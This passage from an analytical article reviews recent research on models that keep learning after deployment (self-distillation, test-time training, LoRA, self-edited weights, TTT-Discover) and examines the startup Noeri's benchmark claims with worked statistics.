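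SDPO depends on how well a model can interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, but it did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters. A company that wants a very small, cheap model may need to train a larger one with SDPO first and then distil it.

### Learning from examples

Often a company has no comments on its agent's mistakes but does have good examples, such as decisions by its best claims handlers. Shenfeld and colleagues, including Hübotter, used self-distillation for this case. The teacher's prompt contains the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way, while the student's prompt contains only the question. As in SDPO, the student is trained on answers it generates itself.

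The teacher has to be right without being too different from the student. On a test of tool calls, Qwen2.5 7B got 42% right by itself and 100% when shown an expert's answer. With that answer, its probabilities differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same expert answers. The student could therefore learn the task with a smaller change.

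Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool calls and medical questions in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model learned and kept all three. Ordinary fine-tuning on the medical questions had reduced the reasoning model's accuracy to 23.5%, while self-distillation using the same final answers raised it to 43.7%.

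They also tested whether a model could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training. Some questions asked about the facts directly, while others relied on them indirectly, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
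| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did very well, but giving the model the right article did slightly better without changing any parameters. Real search tools sometimes fetch the wrong article, so this comparison overstates how well they work. Even so, an insurer that can reliably look up a fact has little reason to train it into a model, and can correct a database entry in seconds.

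Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning and four times as long, because the model has to write its own answers during training. It did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at seven billion and seven points at 14 billion. The trained models also picked up odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

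Experts wrote the examples in these experiments, but an agent at work mostly gets messier data, such as a customer's complaint or a half-finished correction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter, Krause and others used this kind of data in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). Their work is closer to Noeri's promise that every correction becomes a lesson.

### Learning while reading

SDPO and Shenfeld's method both need someone or something to supply feedback or an example. Test-time training needs only the text in front of the model, and updates the parameters as the model reads:

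Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here W is the set of parameters and t counts the tokens. The model predicts token t before reading it, and ℓₜ is the error of that prediction. ∇ℓₜ is the gradient of that error, and the step size η is a small number. If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the parameter's new value is 0.48.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), which Choi and Guestrin co-authored, used this to help models read very long texts. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so every token takes more computation as the text gets longer. The paper's model looks back directly at only about the last 8,000 tokens, and anything it retains from earlier text is stored in its updated parameters. It makes one update per thousand tokens, using the average gradient, because single-token updates were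 slow and unstable.

In a small preliminary experiment, such updates barely improved the predictions of a model trained in the ordinary way. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting parameters, W₀, to make the updates more effective. They updated the model on each training text, measured its error along the way, and adjusted W₀ to lower the error after updating.

To limit forgetting, the updates change only one type of layer, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each updated part also has a second layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in its original training.

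The three-billion-parameter model predicted a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, slightly better than a standard model did and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was bad at recalling details. When the researchers hid a number in a text of that length, the standard model found it 86% of the time and theirs found it 5% of the time. An insurer could use such a model to get the gist of a huge case file but not to find the policy number in it.

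In these experiments, the model also returned to W₀ before each new text. This prevents lasting damage, but nothing the model learns from one claim carries over to the next. So far the method serves as a kind of memory for the current job, though other researchers have used test-time training to search for solutions to a single hard problem.

### Changing only a small part of the model

Noeri lists "lightweight updates" among its research topics. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

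new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W. Their product is the same size as W, but it can change the output in only 16 independent directions instead of 4,096.

This makes training cheaper and easy to undo. An insurer could keep one base model with a small add-on for hail claims and another for theft, and removing an add-on would restore the base model exactly. A small add-on can still do harm while it is switched on, since even a few numbers can affect everything the model writes.

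*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) used an even smaller update, training only about 100,000 numbers in a model with seven billion parameters. The model attempted each maths problem several times, and training rewarded the attempts that agreed with the most common answer, so it didn't need correct answers. The model scored 76.67% on a standard set of 500 problems, slightly better than the researchers' own version trained with correct answers. When most attempts make the same mistake, this training reinforces it. Vakada and colleagues found that the most common answer was more likely to be correct when more of the attempts agreed.

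*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), with Choi as last-named author, combined LoRA with self-distillation for images. An image generator first drew a picture from a request, such as one for two red cups. A second model, the critic, compared the picture with the request. If the picture showed three cups, the critic's comments led to a revised request that stressed exactly two. The generator given the revised request then acted as teacher to the same generator given the original request.

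The score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, rose from 0.747 to 0.808, and to 0.882 with a stronger critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a harder version of the test, the original critic's comments did not help until the researchers also checked that each revised request led to a better picture. A company that trains on feedback should probably make the same check, because even a sensible comment may not lead to a better result.

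The system trained only on pictures that the critic had rejected. Scores rose most on requests that the generator had handled badly, and fell by one to four points out of 100 on those it had handled well. An insurer that trains its agent only on claims where handlers overruled it could see a similar decline on other claims. It might prevent this by also including, in each round of training, some claims that the agent got right.

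### A model that edits itself

In all these methods, an algorithm uses gradients to calculate the new parameters. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) let the model write its own training data and choose some of the settings, but ordinary fine-tuning still changed the parameters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the training altogether.

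Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, had access to its own parameters and its graded answers to maths problems. It could write code to change the parameters, run the edited version up to 20 times and compare the results with the original's. The software blocked it from using gradients or training. Before the model submitted an edit, the system tested the edit on practice problems the model could not see. The model then decided whether to submit it.

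The best edit, which added 0.5 to one kind of internal setting throughout the network, raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish its answers. On one problem, it repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. In an earlier session, 80.5% of its practice answers hit a shorter length limit, but 96% of those it completed were correct. The edit thus helped mostly by getting the model to finish, and there is no sign that the model learned new mathematics.

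Fan and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first eight sessions and never fell. The model withdrew its edit in five of them, and each of the other three produced a better version than the one before. But every session started from the original parameters, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. The procedure also did not guarantee that each new version would be better than the previous one, because the model compared each edit with the original.

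The same model also partly repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged by overwriting a few rows of one matrix with random numbers. It found the damaged matrix and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Among smaller models in the same family, the one with two billion parameters made no edits, and the one with nine billion reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

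This is an impressive result for a method that needs no training equipment, but the method cannot yet teach a model a job. The model fixed a fault it could detect by examining itself. That would not reveal facts about a job, such as that an insurer accepts claims up to five days late.

### What could go wrong over months of use

Shenfeld and colleagues trained their model on three skills in a row, but an agent that learns at work might update itself every week for years, and small losses could add up. SDPO lowered the average score on the four other tests from 43.5 to 42.4, or about 2.5%. If twelve monthly updates each caused the same proportional loss, the score would fall by about a quarter in a year (1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26). The losses might level off instead, but the experiments are too short to show whether they would.

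*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests a longer sequence. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on invented facts and tracked each fact through 20 to 100 later additions. They say it is still undecided whether facts can accumulate this way. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but often couldn't use it, with a gap of 27.4 points between the two. Training on many different wordings cut the gap to 5.4 points.

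In a survey of recursive self-improvement, Wen also lists interactions between updates as a central constraint, along with the quality of feedback and the need for independent tests. A new tool for fetching endorsements and a newly trained model might each help the insurer's agent, but the model might have learned from claims the agent handled without the tool. The insurer would have to test them together, on both old and new kinds of work. It should also keep earlier versions so it can go back if a slow decline shows up later.

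Sometimes a company wants its model to forget an old rule, for example when the insurer changes its deadline for late claims from five days to three. If the rule is in the agent's instructions, someone can change one number and know that the old text is gone. If the model learned the rule from thousands of corrections, the insurer needs new examples, another round of training and tests to check that the old rule doesn't come back in unusual cases. Rules that change often are therefore better kept in the harness, while training makes more sense for lasting skills, such as reading a repair estimate or knowing when to ask for a second photograph.

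## How could such a system find new scientific results?

When the aim is a scientific discovery, there are no correct answers to learn from, so a model has to learn from scores instead. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than any earlier one. If R(s) is the score of solution s and r is the current record, a discovery is any s for which

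R(s) > r

A search for a mathematical construction can fail 25,599 times and still succeed if the next attempt sets a record, whereas an insurer needs an agent that gets nearly every claim right. The model used in the search doesn't have to be good at anything else either, so researchers can train it on a single problem, keep the answer and discard the model.

Choi and Guestrin co-authored the paper, and Guestrin was one of its two advisers. None of the five core contributors is on Noeri's founding team, but the code is public, so Noeri can use the method as freely as anyone else.

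### Training on a single problem

The method, TTT-Discover, needs a description of the problem and a program that scores solutions. In the main experiments the model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. Each step of the loop goes as follows:

1. The system picks eight starting solutions from an archive of earlier attempts.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each one, 512 in all. An attempt consists of some reasoning followed by code.
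3. The scoring program checks each result and scores it. Invalid results get zero.
4. The training algorithm updates a LoRA add-on to make the best attempts more probable.
5. The new solutions and their scores go into the archive.

After 50 steps, the model has made 25,600 attempts. It learns from its scores, whereas the test-time training described earlier taught a model to predict the text it was reading.

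Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which can be the wrong goal. Suppose one approach to a problem always scores 5, while a riskier one scores 0 three times out of four and 10 the fourth time. Their averages are 5 and 2.5, so ordinary training favours the safe approach. But if the record is 8, only the risky one can break it. For each starting solution, TTT-Discover instead maximises

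J = log(average of e^(βR))

where β controls how much extra weight high scores get. With β = 1, the safe approach is worth 5 and the risky one is worth log((3 × e⁰ + e¹⁰) / 4), or about 8.6.

The formula also determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. An attempt's advantage is e^(βR) divided by the group's average of e^(βR), minus 1. (The full method also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model.) Here are the advantages for four attempts that score 6, 7, 7 and 8:

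| Score | Score minus average | New advantage, β = 1 | New advantage, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.99 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.82 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.82 |
| 8 | +1 | +1.14 | +2.63 |

At β = 3, training discourages the average attempts almost as much as the worst one. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small one had little effect later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore had the system adjust β separately for each starting solution.

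To choose what to reuse, the system ranks the solutions in the archive by

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best score of any attempt that started from the solution, and P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T counts all the expansions so far, and n counts those of this solution and its descendants. c sets the weight of the second term, which gives rarely expanded solutions a chance. Using the best score rather than the average again favours risk. A solution that led to scores of 3, 3 and 9 has a higher Q than one that led to 6, 6 and 6.

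The researchers tested training and the reuse of earlier attempts separately on the task of writing a fast GPU program. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds. The model's best program took 5,352 microseconds with neither method, 5,274 with training alone, 2,061 with reuse alone, and 1,203 with both. So most of the gain came from reuse, but the model needed training as well to beat the best human entry. The researchers ran each version only once, on one problem.

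### Records in four fields

| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 (AI) | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 (AI) | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 (AI) | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on Nvidia's H100 chip (lower) | 1,371 µs (human) | 1,161 µs |
| Same program on the older A100 (lower) | 4,531 µs (human) | 2,198 µs |
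| AtCoder contest 39, fishing nets (higher) | 566,997 (human) | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, production planning (higher) | 848,373,282 (AI) | 848,414,228 |
| Cleaning single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 (human) | 0.71 |

The first problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, shows why mathematics suits this method. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets, A and B, so that the most frequent difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces four different differences, once each. As n grows, the lowest achievable maximum count, divided by n, approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. Any explicit split proves an upper bound on this constant, and a computer can check the bound quickly. TTT-Discover found a pattern with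 600 steps that lowered the bound by 0.000048, 16 times the previous AI system's improvement.

With the same number of attempts but no training or reuse, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906, which also beat the earlier record, so training doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The AtCoder winning margins are tiny, about 0.01% or less, though enough for first place. In contest 39, the system also started from an earlier AI's program that would have come fifth. The GPU program, which performs a step used in the protein-structure system AlphaFold, is more impressive because it took less than half as long as the best human version on the A100. On a second GPU task, the method did not beat the best human programmers, and on a circle-packing problem it only equalled the record.

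A run on Tinker, the Thinking Machines Lab service, cost about $500, or two cents an attempt. That seems to leave out the cost of the machines that run and score the code, and in mathematics each attempt could use up to ten minutes of computing.

### Searching with a fixed model

The earlier Erdős record came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that never changes its model's parameters. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system picks programs from its database and has a language model modify them. The evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go into the database. Like GEPA, which searches for prompts, AlphaEvolve is designed to keep some variety among its candidates.

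In mathematics, the evolving program is often a search method. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time and scores the best construction it finds, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. One call to the language model can therefore lead to many trials that each take little compute.

Free successors such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use similar loops, but much of their machinery may be unnecessary. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), each method had a budget of $20 per result. A simple method that based new attempts on earlier ones equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, and independent attempts did so on four. Such results may not hold at other budgets, since Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the ranking of three search strategies changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy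 that ranked worst with one starting point ranked best with forty.

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper alternative to training. It keeps TTT-Discover's search but replaces the training with written notes, so the model's parameters stay fixed. Every few steps, the model adds to two lists, one of practical lessons about writing valid code and one of ideas that have raised scores. It reads from both before later attempts.

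With gpt-oss-120b, the notes lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380862. That also beat the company Together AI's bound of 0.380871, which *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists as the record in June. Across five mathematical problems, the notes always beat the published scores for training, with 83% to 85% less computation. Liu and colleagues did not try GPU programs, where training had helped most. But a company might now do better with good notes than with training on mathematical problems, which were half the case for updating parameters.

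In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained only a small model, usually with eight billion parameters, to suggest changes, while a larger open-weight model with fixed parameters wrote the code. This resembles Choi's microbiology project, in which a small model learned to use larger ones. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, with gpt-oss-120b writing the code, training just the small model cost about 58% less than training the large one and scored almost as well (83.19 against 83.72). With the stronger GLM-5.2 writing the code, the score reached 91.89, above the best human result of 89.10. The small model's suggestions were useful, but its owner still needed a strong model to turn them into code.

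### Why the score matters so much

All these systems need a score they can compute thousands of times. TTT-Discover also needs the score to rise gradually as solutions improve. If the only possible results were "new record" and "no new record", it would learn nothing before its first success, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important direction for future work is problems that have yes-or-no results or lack a reliable check.

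A quick score can still reward the wrong thing. The winning GPU program stores some numbers at lower precision, which the contest's organisers said was within the rules but could cause errors in full-scale use. Designing a good score also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

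The biology result has a similar weakness. Single-cell sequencing measures which genes each cell is using by counting RNA molecules, but it misses many of them. The benchmark divides the observed molecules into two groups, has a program clean up one group, and measures how well the result predicts the other. TTT-Discover improved an existing program using data from the pancreas, and the new version also did better on blood and lung data. OpenEvolve, which has no training step, scored 0.70 on the blood data, compared with 0.71 for TTT-Discover. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the work, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights. Nobody has yet used the improved program to learn anything new about cells.

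Laboratory work is much harder to fit into such a loop. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, but in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If testing a new protein takes two weeks, a laboratory that can test 512 proteins at once would need almost two years for TTT-Discover's 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts. A laboratory that can test only ten at once would need about 98 years.

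The laboratory could train a model to predict its test results and use the predictions as a quick score. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of proteins will tend to pick ones whose predicted scores are too high. The laboratory would have to test the leading candidates themselves, retrain the model on the results and search again.

AI can learn something from real experiments with far fewer attempts. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), from the biotechnology company Owkin, describes agents that looked for genes which, when switched off, produce a particular change in cells. Agents that received results as they went found 166% to 185% more of these genes than random selection did. Random selection is a weak baseline, and Owkin used frontier models rather than small specialised ones.

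### Do small models have an advantage?

Noeri says small, specialised models make scientific search affordable. This claim is most convincing when testing is nearly free, because the model then accounts for much of the total cost. In a laboratory, the experiments usually cost far more than the model. If each protein test costs $100, 500 tests with a model that charges two cents per suggestion cost $50,010. The same budget covers 490 tests with a model that charges $2 per suggestion. The expensive model is therefore the better buy if its suggestions cut the number of tests needed by more than 2%. A small model could still be the better choice if it learned from a laboratory's unpublished results, but its advantage would then come from that data rather than its lower price.

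Model size also mattered in TTT-Discover. With the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 8B, the method reached 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, slightly worse than the best human result. Setting the record required a model about 15 times larger. But that model was open-weight, and it beat results from systems built on closed models, so a research group can set records of this kind without a frontier laboratory's permission.

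The most important recent discoveries came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Anthropic's AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's AI established the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson describes both results in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). No small specialised model has produced a comparable result in mathematics.

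A startup can take part in such work without owning the model. In November, Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

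f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that some bit always has at least a minimum influence, and that this minimum depends on how much the polynomial varies and on its degree, but not on the number of bits.

The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, so an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer. For yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

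PSI's research system found the proof on the third day of a run on the company's own infrastructure, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system used a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what role the harness played compared with the model. Running the same model in a simple harness would help to answer that. For now, the case shows that a small company can own the system, do the run and get the credit while depending on a model that most of its competitors can't get access to.

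Noeri has not announced a new scientific result and has disclosed little about its scientific work. It lists discovery as one of its four research areas and describes AI for science as a more recent passion of Choi's. Its November tests include benchmarks in biology and drug discovery. Its home page mentions no laboratory, drug company or other scientific partner, and no separate product for scientists.

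## Do Noeri's test results support its claims?

The results Noeri published on 23 November cover business work as well as science. The company ran its improvement loop on eight benchmarks and concluded that the resulting systems "outperform Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol" at a fraction of the cost. For each benchmark, Noeri reports results for two or three versions of its system, which differ in score and cost, and for each closed model at three or four effort settings. The table shows the highest score on each side.

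| Benchmark | What it tests | Noeri's best score | Best closed score | Cost per task, Noeri / closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Questions in finance and law | 66.0 ± 1.1 | 55.4 ± 1.2 (Opus) | $0.131 / $0.524 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Office tasks in a company's databases | 50.4 ± 3.8 | 35.8 ± 3.8 (Opus) | $0.021 / $0.388 |
| Harvey LAB | Complete legal assignments | 40.5 ± 2.9 | 18.5 ± 2.8 (Opus) | $0.923 / $6.40 |
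| AutomationBench | Workflows across several business apps | 67.8 ± 3.5 | 56.0 ± 3.7 (Opus) | $0.488 / $0.348 |
| HealthBench Professional | Healthcare answers | 66.1 ± 2.4 | 61.0 ± 2.6 (Sol) | $0.024 / $0.012 |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | Drug discovery | 75.7 ± 5.4 | 75.8 ± 5.8 (Sol) | $0.295 / $0.418 |
| LabBench2 | Biology research | 80.0 ± 2.7 | 81.4 ± 2.7 (Sol) | $0.083 / $0.134 |
| MLCR | Reasoning over long medical records | 79.9 ± 3.6 | 79.9 ± 3.7 (Opus) | $0.020 / $0.147 |

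Noeri leads on five benchmarks and is level or slightly behind on three. Its top system is cheaper on six of the eight. It costs 14 cents more per task than Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench and twice as much as GPT-6.2 Sol on HealthBench Professional. Another Noeri system scores almost the same on HealthBench Professional (65.8) for half Sol's price.

Noeri's results on the two science benchmarks are its least impressive. At a slightly lower effort setting, Sol scored 74.6 on DrugDiscoveryBench for 30.1 cents a task, practically the same score as Noeri's at the same price. On LabBench2, Sol at that setting scored 79.3 for 9.8 cents, against Noeri's 80.0 for 8.3 cents. These tests show only a small saving, though Noeri argues that cheap specialised models will make scientific search affordable.

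### Which gaps are larger than chance

The number after each ± is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured average. If a system would pass half of all possible tasks of some kind, it might pass 46 or 55 of a random hundred. For tasks that end in a pass or a fail, the standard error of the pass rate p over n tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a 50% pass rate on 100 tasks, the standard error is five percentage points. Four times as many tasks would halve it. Running each task several times also helps, but it can't make up for having few tasks. The errors of about six points on DrugDiscoveryBench imply that Noeri used roughly 50 tasks at most.

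Both scores in a comparison have an error. If these errors are a and b, the error in the gap between the scores is √(a² + b²). For Harvey LAB this is √(2.9² + 2.8²), or about 4.0 points, so Noeri's 22-point lead is 5.5 times the error in the gap. The ratio is 6.5 for PRBench, 2.7 for EnterpriseOps-Gym, 2.3 for AutomationBench, 1.4 for HealthBench Professional, and below 0.5 for the other three benchmarks.

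If two systems were equally good, chance would produce a ratio above 2 about 5% of the time and one above 1.4 about 16% of the time. The leads on PRBench and Harvey LAB are far too large to be chance, and the leads on EnterpriseOps-Gym and AutomationBench are probably real too. The HealthBench lead could easily be chance.

A paired comparison might settle it, because it looks at how two systems did on the same tasks. Suppose system A passes 60 of 100 tasks and system B passes 50. Treated separately, they have a combined error of 7.0 points, so the gap is only 1.4 times the error. But suppose A passed 12 tasks that B failed, B passed two that A failed, and they had the same result on the other 86. The error of the gap is then

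√((0.14 − 0.10²) / 100) ≈ 3.6 points

and the ratio doubles to 2.8. Hard tasks tend to be hard for every system, so pairing usually sharpens a comparison in this way.

Taking the best of seven or eight closed-model results also slightly favours the closed models, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one. Opus 5.5's best Harvey LAB score comes from a single run of each task, but this hardly matters because the model scored 18.0 over three runs at a lower effort setting.

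### What the base model contributed

Most of Noeri's systems consist of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and whatever the loop added. On PRBench, Noeri also tested DeepSeek's model alone, so we can separate the loop's contribution from the model's.

For the benchmark *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions, each with 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer. Every criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. An answer about a company merger might earn ten points for the right conclusion and lose five for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An AI grader checks the criteria one by one, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

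| System on PRBench | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, best setting | 40.2 | $0.060 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone, best setting | 48.7 | $0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best setting | 55.4 | $0.524 |
| Noeri, cheapest version | 57.4 | $0.021 |
| Noeri, best version | 66.0 | $0.131 |

Before Noeri applied its loop, DeepSeek's model already beat Sol by 8.5 points but trailed Opus 5.5 by 6.7. Afterward, it led Opus 5.5 by 10.6 points. The loop therefore added 17.3 points, about 11 times the combined error.

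The low price comes from DeepSeek, which charges 60 cents for a million tokens of output, or twice that at peak times (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). Anthropic charges $20 for the same amount from Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Noeri's best PRBench system costs seven times as much per question as DeepSeek's model alone, so part of the saving goes toward better answers. The cheapest version costs only a little more than the base model and is statistically tied with Opus 5.5 at 4% of its price. This is good evidence for Noeri's claim that companies don't always have to choose between an expensive strong model and a cheap weak one.

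The loop may have made the model better at law and finance, or better at producing what PRBench's experts look for, such as a warning about regulatory risk. Longer answers alone don't earn high scores, since Akyürek and colleagues found that some models wrote answers nearly twice as long as those of the best models without matching their scores. The AI grader is a reasonable stand-in for a person. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the AI graders the researchers tried scored 0.60 against experts, and the experts scored 0.59 against each other. But a model can learn to satisfy an expert's checklist without getting better at questions the checklist doesn't cover.

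Sol's score is oddly low. In Akyürek and colleagues' own tests a year earlier, the best models scored 51% on the finance questions and 50% on the legal ones. Noeri may have used a stricter grader, or only the harder half of the benchmark, on which the best scores in those earlier tests were 39% and 37%. Either choice would lower every model's score, so the comparison within Noeri's test could still be fair.

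Noeri's AutomationBench scores depended heavily on the base model. Its best system built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.5, about the same as Opus 5.5's 56.0. The winning score of 67.8 came from a system built on Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at five times the cost. On this benchmark, Noeri has therefore shown a clearly better system and a much cheaper one, but no single system that is both.

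### Would tuning help the closed models too?

Noeri compared specialised systems with general models, which is a fair test for a company that would otherwise use Opus 5.5 without modification. But a company could instead build a specialised harness around a closed model. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on parts of two of Noeri's benchmarks. The researchers work at ServiceNow, the software company that created EnterpriseOps-Gym.

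They had a coding agent improve a plain harness for GPT-5.4, typically using about half of the tasks. Each accepted change had to raise the score on tasks the agent couldn't see. They then put other models, including the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B and the closed GPT-5.5, into the finished harness without adapting it further.

| Test and model | Plain harness | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, IT service tasks: Qwen3.6 27B | 18.2% | 38.8% |
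| EnterpriseOps-Gym, IT service tasks: GPT-5.5 | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| AutomationBench, finance tasks: Qwen3.6 27B | 48.2% | 75.5% |
| AutomationBench, finance tasks: GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 84.9% |

If only the open-weight model gets the tuned harness, it narrowly beats GPT-5.5 on the first test and beats it by 16 points on the second. If both get it, GPT-5.5 wins by nine to ten points on each. Noeri's charts resemble the first comparison. They include no tuned version of Opus 5.5 or Sol, so they can't show whether an open-weight model would still beat a closed one with the same tuning.

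These scores include the tasks that the coding agent learned from, but GPT-5.4 also improved by 15.1 points on unseen EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks and by 29.3 on unseen AutomationBench tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable with Noeri's because Esakkiraja and colleagues used only 103 of the 1,150 tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym and gave credit for partly finished tasks in AutomationBench, while Noeri counts only complete ones.

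Tuning also made the closed model cheaper. GPT-5.4's cost per task on EnterpriseOps-Gym fell from $1.23 to $0.58 because the agent needed about 10 turns instead of 18. On AutomationBench, it fell from $0.14 to $0.10. A tuned Opus 5.5 might therefore be better and cheaper than the version in Noeri's charts, though its tokens would still cost many times as much as DeepSeek's.

Some of the improvement in this study came from working around quirks in the benchmark's server. The EnterpriseOps-Gym server rejects requests that contain certain empty fields, so the tuned harness removes those fields. Codex, OpenAI's ready-made coding agent, does similar cleaning by default. GPT-5.4 scored 41.7% in Codex, compared with 23.3% in the plain harness and 43.7% in the tuned one. Choosing Codex would have gained 18 of the 20 points without any tuning. If Noeri ran Opus 5.5 in a plain harness, Noeri's 14.6-point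 lead on this benchmark could shrink a great deal against Opus in a better harness.

A harness can matter as much in law. In *CS224R Final Writeup*, Stanford students built a legal harness around Qwen3.5 9B for Harvey LAB. With it, the model met 69.14% of the grading criteria, up from 40.29%, with no change to its parameters. The students also tried to train the same skill into the model so that it would work in Harvey's standard harness, but most of their attempts failed.

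### Stronger rivals

Noeri describes Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol as the models most teams deploy today. Opus 5.5 was a respectable baseline. Franzen reports that when it came out in September, it beat Fable 5.1, Anthropic's more expensive flagship, on several important agent benchmarks. But by the time Noeri published its results, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither appears in Noeri's main charts. Three days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields including finance and law, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

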